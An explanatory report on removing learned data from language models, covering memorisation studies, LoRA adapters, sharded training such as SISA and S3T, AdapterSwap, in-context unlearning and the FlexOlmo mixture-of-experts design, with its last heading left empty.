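# Removing learned data from deployed language models through modular adapters, and verifying that removal

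## How a language model keeps training text, and what an adapter adds

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Everything it has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in service. Some of the training text is personal and some is under copyright, and the people concerned may ask the developer to remove it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation has given individuals a right to erasure, with exceptions, since 2018. Removing text from a trained model is much harder than deleting a stored file. One proposed solution is to keep sensitive text out of the main model from the start and use it instead to train an adapter, a small set of added parameters that the operator can later detach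 and delete.

### From a document to the weights

During training the model processes a passage and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss for the passage is

L(θ) = −log ∏ᵢ f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the parameters and f_θ for the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An optimiser works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. A single document therefore touches nearly every parameter, by tiny amounts, and the optimiser mixes those amounts with the ones from other documents in the same batch. Many thousands of further updates land on top.

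*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would get the best possible score under this objective by memorising what follows every prefix in the training set. No real model comes near that, because it doesn't have room for most of the wording. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up around 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or around 7 terabytes of text.

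How much of a document a model retains depends partly on the rest of the training data. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) splits the change in a sequence's loss at each training step into contributions from individual training examples. Each contribution is the product of how sensitive the sequence's loss is to changes in the parameters, how far the example moved the parameters, and how closely the direction of that movement lines up with the direction in which the loss changes fastest. The paper applies this method to Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints and training data. In the 1-billion-parameter model, memorised sequences lined up more closely with their own updates than other text did. The average alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised text that occurred more than five times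 in the data, about 0.25 for rarer memorised text, and about 0.18 for text the model did not memorise. Updates from other documents kept eroding the often-repeated sequences, which apparently lasted because repetition restored them. The rarer sequences lay in directions that later training mostly did not affect.

Researchers differ on how widely memorised text is spread across a model's parameters. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which the memory of a whole paragraph had no single location, depended on many triggers, and was entangled with the model's general command of language. Eichin and colleagues found that the lower layers contributed most to recall, and that they could break the recall of memorised text in the finished model by intervening on a small set of influential parameters. This suggests that a document is not spread evenly over the network, but breaking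 recall does not undo the document's influence. That would mean setting every affected parameter to the value it would have had without the document, and nobody can work out those values from the trained model.

Deleting the source file therefore does not change the model. The weights contain no pointer to the file, and the model runs without the training data. Deletion changes only what the next training run will use. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can treat the training set as a database, finding and removing a record before training, but cannot treat the trained model as one.

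### What counts as memorisation

Memorisation here means that a model retains specific training text that someone could recover from it. In an early demonstration, Carlini and colleagues generated text from OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 samples they suspected were memorised, and confirmed that more than 600 were word-for-word training text. One contained a named person's address, email, phone and fax numbers. Some of the extracted sequences had appeared in only one training document.

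Matching training text is weak evidence of memorisation, because a good model can guess a predictable sentence it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training text with similar text from after the training cutoff. They prompted OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of them, compared with 1.84% of unseen passages, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the matches. For completions of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so guessing could account for only about a twentieth.

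How much a model memorises varies widely from book to book. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the same researchers paired each book in the training data with a later one by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised only if the model gave it a higher probability than anything in the later book. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games*, less than a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. Averages over a corpus don't show this variation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

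A model may never output some of the text it has memorised. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a user making up to 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The rest of the memorised portion is clearly detectable in the model's probabilities but would take an impractical number of queries to produce. Ordinary prompts draw out even less. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared the output of three open models with their full training corpora. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, the longest stretch shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens, against 25 to 32 when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, however, the models often reproduced as much training text as under deliberate attack, most of it software licences,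 code and templates that recur across the web.

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits instead. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from storage. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, their models stored specifics until they reached that capacity, then shifted towards learning reusable patterns. The difference between storing specifics and learning patterns matters for removal because a document can shape a model's abilities even if the model can't quote any of it.

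### What LoRA adds

The commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to adapt one large model to many tasks. The large model, here called the base model, consists mostly of weight matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns, where r, the rank, is small. For an input x the layer computes Wx + BAx, usually with a fixed scaling factor on the second term. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training changes only A and B.

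A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 4, B and A have 4,096 × 4 = 16,384 parameters each, or 32,768 in total, about 0.2% as many as the original matrix. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the matrices in each attention layer of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Even a small adapter can store training data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-string experiment with adapters on frozen models. They measured 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, somewhat below the 3.95 they found when they trained all the weights. At 2 bits, the adapter in the example above could hold about 8 kilobytes, and a large model has hundreds of matrices to adapt. They estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at least 10 megabytes of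 incompressible data, though they extrapolate from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

They also planted secrets in an ordinary fine-tuning task to measure what an adapter memorizes when the training isn't designed to fill it. A random eight-digit identifier carries 26.4 bits. After three passes over the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 of those bits if the identifier appeared in one record, 18.9 if it appeared in four, and 23.8 if it appeared in sixteen. Since the base model was frozen throughout, those bits could only have been stored in A and B. The case for removable modules starts from this fact, and it applies only to what the adapter's own training added, not to text the base model had already absorbed.

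### Loaded beside the model, or merged into it

An operator can run an adapter unmerged or merged. In the unmerged form, A and B stay in a separate file, and the server computes Wx and BAx and adds them. The operator removes the adapter by no longer loading that file. In the merged form, the operator calculates W + BA once, in advance, saves the result as an ordinary weight matrix, and serves that. Merging avoids the extra computation on each request, which is why Hu and colleagues recommended it where speed matters.

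Merging makes the adapter's content part of the main weights, so deleting the adapter file afterward doesn't remove that content, just as deleting the original document didn't. The operator can reverse the merge by subtracting BA, apart from small rounding errors, but only if a copy of A and B survives. Otherwise, the operator needs a clean copy of the base model. Keeping adapters unmerged also saves storage for operators who serve many customers. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take about 354 gigabytes as one base model plus a hundred adapters, and about 35 terabytes as separate full models.

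A system with many adapters needs a router, the component that chooses among them. In *AdapterSwap*, a 2024 system that gives each group of documents its own LoRA adapter, Fleshman and Van Durme use a statistical model that ranks the adapters by comparing the user's query with samples from each group. This router ranked the adapter trained on the relevant document first 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the base model.

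Routers are older than adapters of this kind and also appear inside models. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The experts are often full-sized parts of the network that developers train together with everything else, so they are not necessarily removable even though they are separate. A router that serves every user is part of the shared weights, like the base model, and may have learned from data that someone later wants removed.

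### The standard for successful removal

The forget set consists of the training examples whose removal someone has requested. The usual way to judge a removal is to compare the result with a reference model, trained in the same way but without the forget set. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give formal definitions. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Because training involves random choices, training on D without F yields a distribution of possible models. Exact unlearning means that the removal procedure produces the same distribution. Approximate unlearning means that the distance between the two distributions, under some stated measure, stays below a tolerance τ. Under one popular measure, taken from differential privacy, the probability of any outcome under one procedure may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ.

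Many methods called approximate unlearning offer no such bound. They alter the trained weights until the model behaves roughly like the reference model on some set of tests. The term is generally used in this looser sense.

The reference model, which is trained without the removed data, is not determined by its training data alone. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) notes that the final weights also depend on the order and grouping of the remaining examples, the random seeds, the learning-rate schedule and even the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Anyone who promises to match the reference model bit for bit therefore has to specify which training run they mean.

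The standard also concerns influence. A reference model may still produce text that resembles the deleted document, because it learned similar things from other documents. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw him. A model that refuses every question about the forget set can look perfect on a test of forgetting and yet be quite unlike the reference model, which would answer some of those questions from other sources. Such refusal is a form of suppression, which prevents a model from producing content whether or not the weights still encode it.

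Some removal requests cover more than a list of examples. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose using "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole body of knowledge or behaviour that those examples represent. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for nearly the opposite case, removing a precisely listed forget set. This report uses Yoon and colleagues' narrower meaning because it fits an erasure request.

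### Adapters that hold data and adapters that hide it

The research literature attaches adapters to models for two purposes that are easy to confuse, and removal has opposite effects in the two cases.

In AdapterSwap, the adapter holds the data, so removing the adapter removes content. The developer trains the adapter on a group of documents. To remove one document, the developer discards that adapter and trains a new one on the rest of the group. Retraining involves less than 0.1% as many parameters as the base model has.

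Other researchers start from a base model that already contains the unwanted material and train an adapter to suppress it. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) insert a square matrix U after the feed-forward part of selected layers. U starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. They then compute an update to U that pushes the internal signals for the forget set towards the opposite of those that would make the original answers likely, while disturbing the signals for other text as little as possible. The base model stays frozen, and they state that removing the adapter restores the original computation. *BLADE* (2026), which uses LoRA adapters for the same purpose, lists this reversibility as a practical benefit, since a developer can undo the change. It is a problem for a person who wanted their data deleted, because the content returns when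 the adapter is removed.

Adapters that hide unwanted material are common. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, describes half a dozen methods that use LoRA for unlearning, several of which steer the model's output away from such material. Merging one of these adapters into the base model would keep it from being removed by accident. But anyone with a copy of the original weights would still have the material, and the merged model might only behave as though it were gone.

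### Three positions

One camp would train a separate module on each sensitive portion of the data, so that deleting the data means discarding its module. Another counts only retraining as removal, and would rerun all or part of the training without the forget set. A third would suppress the content in the model's output. Its reason, set out in *SoK* (2025), is that true removal often means modifying all the parameters and is hard to guarantee even then.

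They disagree on three questions. The first is whether the content was ever only in the adapter, since the base model may also have been trained on the same text. The second is whether data protection and copyright law require a developer to keep the content out of the weights, or only to ensure that the model never outputs it. The third is what tests of a finished model, or records of how the developer trained it, can prove about the traces that remain.

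## Training one adapter for each share of the data

Nobody can trace one document's influence through a finished network, so proponents of removable modules would limit in advance which parts of the model it can affect. If each component of a model is trained on its own share of the data, and no information passes between components during training, a document can affect only the component whose share contains it. Deleting that component, or retraining it on the rest of its share, removes the document's influence exactly, without anyone having to measure it.

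Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave this idea its standard form. They decided against differential privacy because it only limits how much any one example can change a model, and a limit of zero would stop the model from learning anything. They also wanted a guarantee that non-experts could follow. It is much easier to explain that the operator has retrained the only part of the system that saw someone's data than to explain differential privacy's bound on a ratio of probabilities.

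### Shards, slices and checkpoints

Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It can be used with any model trained by gradient descent, but they tested it on classifiers, which assign labels to images or records, not on language models.

The developer shuffles the data, divides it into S shards with each example in only one shard, and trains S copies of the model, one per shard. The copies exchange no gradients or parameters. After deployment, every copy processes each input, and the system either takes a majority vote or averages the copies' probabilities.

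To reduce the retraining needed after a removal, the developer cuts each shard into R slices and introduces them one at a time. The copy trains first on slice 1, and the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a record of all the copy's parameters. The copy then trains on slices 1 and 2 together, the developer saves another checkpoint, and so on until the copy has trained on the whole shard. If someone withdraws an example in slice 4, the developer loads the checkpoint saved after slice 3, drops the example, and repeats the training from there. If the example is in slice 1, the developer has to restart training on that shard from the beginning.

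Slicing makes retraining a shard at most 1.5 times as fast on average, however many slices there are. The last stages of training are the longest, because they run over nearly the whole shard, and almost every deletion requires repeating them. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that with R slices, a random deletion requires on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's full training. Sharding saves more computation, since with S shards a single request requires only 1/S of full retraining, even without slices.

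Slicing also takes up storage. With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, a developer keeps 1,000 checkpoints. If the model had 8 billion parameters, each checkpoint would take up 32 gigabytes and the full set 32 terabytes, which would cost about $740 a month at the lowest cloud price that Bourtoule and colleagues quoted. Running every query through all 20 copies of a model that size is a greater obstacle than storage.

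### How many shards a batch of requests touches

A developer who collects requests and handles them together saves some work, because several may fall in the same shard. If requests land at random, a given shard escapes any one of them with probability 1 − 1/S, and escapes all k of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k).

With 20 shards, 10 requests affect about 8 of them and 50 requests affect about 18.5. Bourtoule and colleagues express the same result as the number of examples to process, and they found that sharding stopped saving time at around three requests per shard. For 20 shards that is 60 requests, which affect 19.1 shards according to the formula, so nearly everything has to be retrained.

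Their measured speed-ups, with 20 shards and 50 slices, follow the same pattern. Retraining was 4.63 times faster than starting from scratch for 8 requests on a set of shopping records, 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times faster for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The formula alone gives about 3, 1.7 and 1.2, and slicing can increase these speed-ups by up to 50%.

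Bourtoule and colleagues argue that real request rates are low enough for this to work. Citing figures from Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, they estimate about one request per million data points. Their largest dataset had 1.3 million examples, so it would receive one or two requests. At the same rate, a corpus of a billion documents would receive about a thousand, enough to affect every one of 20 shards. A developer could use more shards, but each copy would then learn from less data.

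Predicting which users will ask for their data to be removed helps the developer. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries, where people in one country were ten times as likely to withdraw their data as people in another. Grouping the likely withdrawals into a few small shards reduced the expected retraining. Accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4% because the shards were now unequal in size, but the model trained on each shard still had one vote.

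*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that this kind of sharding guarantees exact removal only when deletion requests don't depend on the models the developer has published. But people may withdraw their data because of something they saw a model do. The deletions then depend partly on how the data was randomly divided into shards, so the shards left after deletion no longer look like a fresh random division of the remaining data. Choosing each shard independently, so that shards may overlap, makes it possible to give a guarantee for these requests too.

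The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each copy sees only a fraction of the data and voting recovers only part of the loss. On the simpler tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, top-five accuracy (the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19 points in the 39-request test. The loss was much smaller when the copies started from a shared pretrained model, which had already learned what the shards had in common. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a model trained on ImageNet to a smaller image dataset in ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point and first-guess accuracy by about four.

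### Adapter layers that switch off

Adapters extend this use of a shared starting model. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) use LoRA adapters to avoid any immediate retraining, because they are concerned that retraining even one component can interrupt a commercial service. They assume that deletion requests concern only the private data used for fine-tuning, not the base model's training text.

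Their system, S3T, also divides the data into shards and slices, but assigns each slice to a different group of layers in the network. At first, only the adapters in the top layers, nearest the output, are active, and they train on slice 1. S3T then freezes those adapters and trains the next group down on slices 1 and 2, and so on down the network. The researchers also tried working up from the bottom, but training did not converge. Each group therefore depends only on its own slice and the earlier ones. If someone withdraws an example from slice 3, the operator switches off the third and later groups by setting their adapter matrices to zero. The first two groups had finished training before slice 3 was added, so they remain usable, and one set of adapters replaces the series of checkpoints that SISA stores.

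A deletion from slice 1 affects every group, because they all depend on that slice. S3T therefore trains several sets of adapters for each shard, each with the slices in a different order. For four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1, so that each slice comes first once. After a deletion from slice 1, the first set is useless, but the 2-3-4-1 set still has the groups trained on slices 2, 3 and 4, so the operator switches to it. If the next deletion is from slice 2, the best remaining choice is the 3-4-1-2 set, which still has the groups trained on slices 3 and 4.

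Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measure capacity by the expected number of deletions before the whole system needs retraining. Suppose there are m shards of L slices each. With a single order, the system fails once deletions have hit the first slice of every shard, which means m particular slices out of mL. If deletions fall at random, the expected number is about

mL(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).

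With B orders, deletions must hit mB slices before nothing is left, so the sum runs to 1/(mB). For five shards of four slices, that gives about 46 deletions with one order and 72 with four. In a test with these settings on image data, SISA without retraining ran out of working models after about 40. Keeping more than L orders doesn't raise the limit, because with L orders every slice already comes first in one of them, but it makes a good set more likely to survive.

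The extra orders take little space. With five shards of six slices and an image model of 1.2 gigabytes, going from one order to six raised adapter storage from 0.21 to 1.26 gigabytes and measured capacity from 66 to 124 deletions. The larger drawback is longer training before launch, since each order needs its own training run. On a standard image dataset, after 1,000 requests, SISA had spent 2.8 times as long on deletions as S3T, and retraining after every request had taken 25 times as long as S3T.

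Before any deletion, training this way reduced language models' accuracy only slightly. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, to follow instructions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, S3T scored 43.6%, 51.6% and 59.6%, compared with 43.3%, 51.8% and 59.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gap was on a test of truthfulness, where the smallest model scored 43.0% with S3T and 46.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. As the researchers removed slices, most of the Llama results barely changed, but scores fell more on MMLU and a set of science questions, and accuracy fell considerably on some text-classification tasks that used an older, weaker model.

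S3T can't divide the data very finely because it must train enough layers on each slice to learn from it. In a test on a smaller language model, using one layer per slice performed poorly, and the Llama models had only four slices, with eight or ten layers each. One person's deletion request therefore switches off at least a quarter of a shard's training, although most of the people whose data is in that slice didn't request deletion.

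This also means that S3T is exact in a weaker sense than SISA. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues count a removal as exact if no active component has trained on the deleted example. The reference model would still have learned from the rest of that slice, whereas S3T's model goes without that data until the operator retrains it. This probably makes no difference to the person who requested the removal, since nothing that learned from their data is still running, but the service's other users get a model that has learned from less data.

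### One adapter for each collection of documents

AdapterSwap divides the data by subject or by who may see it. In Fleshman and Van Durme's example, a cardiologist and an accountant at a hospital both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The router selects only from the adapters each person may use, so the cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records, while the accountant's comes from payroll and supply costs. Dividing the data this way also allows removal, because the text an owner has withdrawn is confined to known adapters.

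To test this, Fleshman and Van Durme took about 1.06 million web pages from 21 sites, including a travel agency, newspapers and scientific journals, and trained one adapter per site for each of four base models with about 7 billion parameters. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured how well it predicted the second half, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and one that gives each correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

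| Base model | Adapter trained on the page | Same adapter, retrained without the page | Router's choice, all adapters allowed | Router's choice, correct adapter barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2.9 | 13.4 | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 1.7 | 25.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 15.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 |

The figures in the first column are so low that the adapters must have nearly memorized many pages, which is unsurprising after ten passes over the same text. Retraining without the pages raised perplexity sharply, but less than preventing the router from using the site's adapter at all, probably because the retrained adapter had still learned the site's style from its other pages. These numbers confirm that removal has a visible effect, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them, because an adapter retrained from scratch without a page has learned nothing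 from it. The guarantee covers only the adapter, not the router or the base model.

Fleshman and Van Durme found that retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computing time than fine-tuning on the whole dataset. That figure must be for one of the smallest sites. The sites ranged from about 10,600 to 85,600 pages, and if training time is proportional to the number of pages, retraining the adapter for the largest would take about 12 times less. Splitting the data into smaller shares would shorten each removal without adding much to the initial training, since the total computing time stayed roughly the same however they divided the pages.

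### Separation by document

Most people would ask a developer to remove far less than a site or a quarter of a shard. *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs* (Grimes, Kuo and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents an adapter that works at the level of the document. During fine-tuning, each document updates its own small set of parameters. The operator can then remove any combination of documents at once, without retraining, and can include a document for one query and leave it out for another in the same batch. The researchers report strong results on TOFU, a benchmark that tests whether a model has forgotten invented authors. This support comes from a test rather than from an argument like the one behind SISA.

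Researchers have also pursued the same aim by changing how the main model trains. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) found in controlled experiments that natural-sounding text is hard to remove once a model has memorised it. The paper proposes giving each training sequence an identifier that helps confine what the model memorises from that sequence to a separate part of the network.

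*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), from researchers at the German information security centre CISPA, uses a related technique called gradient routing, which masks training updates so that particular data changes only particular parameters. The developer first groups the training data by meaning and divides the model's parameters into blocks. A small router then selects which block receives the main update for each group. To remove data, the developer applies an existing approximate unlearning method to the relevant block alone. On TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, the model kept more of its general ability than with other methods, while forgetting and the remaining privacy risk were about the same.

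This method concentrates a document's influence in one block but doesn't fully confine it there, because the model still uses all its blocks to make each prediction. Even if the mask is perfect and a document changes only block A, block A affects the signals that reach block B, or the error passed back to it, when the model later trains on other text. The document therefore indirectly influences what block B learns. SISA avoids this by training its copies separately, and S3T by switching off every group that trained after the deleted slice was added. With clustered gradient routing, deleting the block would not give the developer the model that training without the document would have produced, so the unlearning is still approximate.

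### Keeping the data in the prompt

The simplest way to keep data out of the weights is not to train on it. A language model can often learn a task from a few worked examples placed before the question, which is called in-context learning. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, point out that exact removal then takes almost no computation, since the parameters never change. They presented a later version, *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, at ICML in 2025.

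Deleting an example from the prompt isn't always enough to remove its influence. A good selection method looks at the whole dataset, for instance by clustering the examples and taking the most typical one from each cluster. Even an example that never appeared in a prompt might have shifted a cluster's centre and so changed which other examples were chosen. Exact removal therefore requires repeating the selection without the withdrawn example, and clustering takes longer the more data there is.

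The researchers' method, ERASE, rounds each cluster's centre to the nearest point on a randomly placed grid. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts a centre so slightly that it nearly always rounds to the same point, and nothing needs to change. ERASE recomputes the cluster only when the rounded centre moves. As the dataset grows, recomputing is needed less often but takes proportionally more computation, so the expected computation per deletion doesn't depend on the size of the dataset or the model. On several of 15 difficult tasks, a Llama model with three or four examples in its prompt did as well as one fine-tuned on the data. On others it did worse, and the researchers could not predict which tasks would suit the method.

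Each query then takes more computation, because the model has to process the examples in the prompt again. Muresanu and colleagues calculate when this extra computation exceeds what is saved on deletions. On a task about sports, retraining the fine-tuned model after one deletion took about 71 trillion arithmetic operations. A query took 7.0 billion operations with the fine-tuned model and 20.7 billion with two examples in the prompt. The prompt therefore takes less computation overall if the service receives fewer than about 5,200 queries per deletion request. The limit is about 2,600 with four examples, and about 2,700 for SISA with four copies, since every query has to run through all four.

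A popular service would receive far more queries than that between deletions. But those figures come from fine-tuning on small datasets, where retraining takes little compute. With more data, retraining takes more compute while the prompt stays the same length, so the comparison shifts in favour of the prompt. A harder limit is how much the model can learn from a prompt. A few examples can show it what kind of answer is wanted, but they can't replace the text each AdapterSwap adapter trained on, which averaged more than 50 million tokens.

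### What separate shares cannot learn from one another

In all methods that keep components fully separate, learning from one share of the data doesn't help the model learn from another. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training another model to weight each copy's vote. This improved accuracy only modestly, and because the extra model would also learn from users' data, a deletion might require retraining it too. S3T lets later slices within a shard build on earlier ones, but as a result it must switch off the later layers when someone withdraws data from an earlier slice.

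Combining adapters after training can work poorly. When Fleshman and Van Durme averaged the two adapters that the router ranked highest, perplexity rose to 14.4 for Falcon, 19.5 for Llama-2, 34.8 for Mistral and 588 for Gemma. These results were worse than those after removing the page and retraining, even though the correct adapter was one of the two at least 82% of the time. Earlier work that they cite found that averaging can help with questions on subjects that none of the adapters covers, but only if all the adapters started from the same random values.

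Separate adapters can help a model recall the contents of a single collection. AdapterSwap's adapters tended to do better when each covered fewer pages, probably because each had more parameters per page. In another test, the researchers added a year's news to Falcon one month at a time. A model trained on each month in turn quickly got worse at predicting the first month's articles, and a single adapter retrained on all the months so far also got worse as more were added. The separate adapter for the first month did as well at the end as at the beginning, because it was not changed when later months were added.

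How much a developer loses therefore depends on how the data is divided. Random shards split up related material, whereas a newspaper's archive or a hospital's records already form a unit and usually have one owner who might withdraw them. FlexOlmo divides the data by owner, with owners training their modules separately, and the Separable Expert Architecture divides it by user.

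## Removable modules for data owners and individual users

FlexOlmo is a language model for organisations that want to let others benefit from their data without handing it over. Privacy law may stop a hospital from sharing records, and a publisher may license its archive for a few years and want it out of the model afterwards. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for such a model: nobody should need access to all the data at once, and removing an owner's module should completely remove that owner's data. A team led from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released the model in July 2025.

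### An expert trained beside a frozen public model

Every data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner turns a copy of it into a small mixture-of-experts model with two experts per layer. Both experts begin as copies of the public model's feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. The owner freezes one expert and the rest of the public model, including the attention layers, and trains the other expert on its own data. It then contributes the trained expert without sharing the data.

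Each data owner trains a new expert alongside the same frozen expert. This keeps the new experts from drifting too far apart, so they can be combined in one model even though they were trained separately. Without this coordinated training, the average benchmark score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

With n owners, each layer of the combined model has n + 1 experts: the public one, M_pub, and the owners' M₁ to Mₙ. A router scores every expert for each token. If x is the token's internal representation, a list of 4,096 numbers, the scores and the layer's output are

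r(x) = W_r x,

y = Σᵢ softmax(r(x))ᵢ Mᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the k experts with the highest scores, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The matrix W_r has one row per expert. An owner's row starts as the average of numerical summaries of 1,000 of its documents, and then trains together with its expert on that owner's data alone. The public expert's row stays frozen.

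This way of training the router has a weakness. Each owner's row learns only when to prefer its own expert to the public one, and never competes with the other owners' rows. A news expert might learn to outscore the public expert on news and also, by accident, outscore the poetry expert on poems. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number bᵢ to each owner's score, so that expert i is preferred to the public one only if

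rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x.

The expert is now chosen only when it beats the alternatives by a margin, which pushes it to specialise in text typical of its owner. Without this bias, the average score fell from 46.7 to 45.8.

To drop an owner, the operator deletes the owner's expert and the matching row of W_r in every layer. The operator doesn't have to retrain the model, because the softmax divides the weight among the remaining experts. For example, if the news, public and maths experts score 2, 1 and 0 for a token, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the news expert, the public and maths weights become 0.73 and 0.27.

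No other component trained on the departing owner's data or on anything its expert produced, so removing the expert leaves the model that the other owners would have built without that owner. The removal is therefore exact in the same sense as with separately trained shards. An optional step makes it less exact, because it tunes the combined router on public documents chosen for their resemblance to each owner's data, and the router may retain information from that selection. Skipping the step lowers scores by about one point on average.

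The newspaper's owner would have to retrain the expert to erase one article and keep the rest. Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, around a thousand times as much text as a typical AdapterSwap adapter. But the owner still has the data and can retrain without involving anyone else.

### Performance, opting out and extraction

Seven datasets stood in for the closed data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. Shi and colleagues report that adding the experts improved on the public model by 41% on average, but the averages in their results give smaller gains. The average score rose by 30% with three owners' experts, from 36.9 to 47.8, and by 24% with all seven, from 42.4 to 52.4. Maths and coding account for about two-thirds of the gain in the three-expert test. The public model could barely do either, scoring 8.1 in maths and 1.0 in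 coding, while the combined model scored 50.7 and 17.3.

Comparing FlexOlmo with a mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data together better shows how much separate training lowers performance. The joint model scored 51.5, against 47.8 for FlexOlmo, but took about twice as much computation to train. When the researchers gave the joint model half the data to equalize the computation, it scored 46.3. FlexOlmo also beat the best earlier method of combining separately trained models, which scored 43.4. FlexOlmo takes more computation to run than the public model because each token passes through four experts and uses 20 billion of the 37 billion parameters.

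To test opting out, the researchers removed the news expert. The score for writing news fell, and scores on other tasks hardly changed. This shows that the model still works after a removal, but it is weak evidence that the news data is gone. In the news task, the model continued a short news article and another language model graded the quality of the result. The public model already scored 76.0 without the news dataset, compared with 80.7 for the full combination, so little of the score depended on that dataset. A model could also write worse news and still recite a particular article. As with SISA, the evidence for removal is the way the experts were trained.

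Until an owner withdraws, other people have access to its expert and may be able to extract training text from it. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the maths dataset, on which the maths expert had been trained for three passes. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document, generated ten continuations of 256 tokens, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The same attack recovered 60% of documents from a model they had deliberately overtrained on a small dataset.

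The public model, which had not trained on the maths data, "leaked" 0.1% of the documents, probably by guessing predictable text. An ordinary model trained further on the maths data leaked 1.6%, and the combined model with the maths expert leaked 0.7%. The combined model's lower rate is somewhat reassuring for an owner whose expert is only available through a service, but less so if the weights are public, since anyone can then run the maths expert with fewer other experts to dilute it. The researchers advise owners of private or sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy before contributing them.

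### Successors that share more

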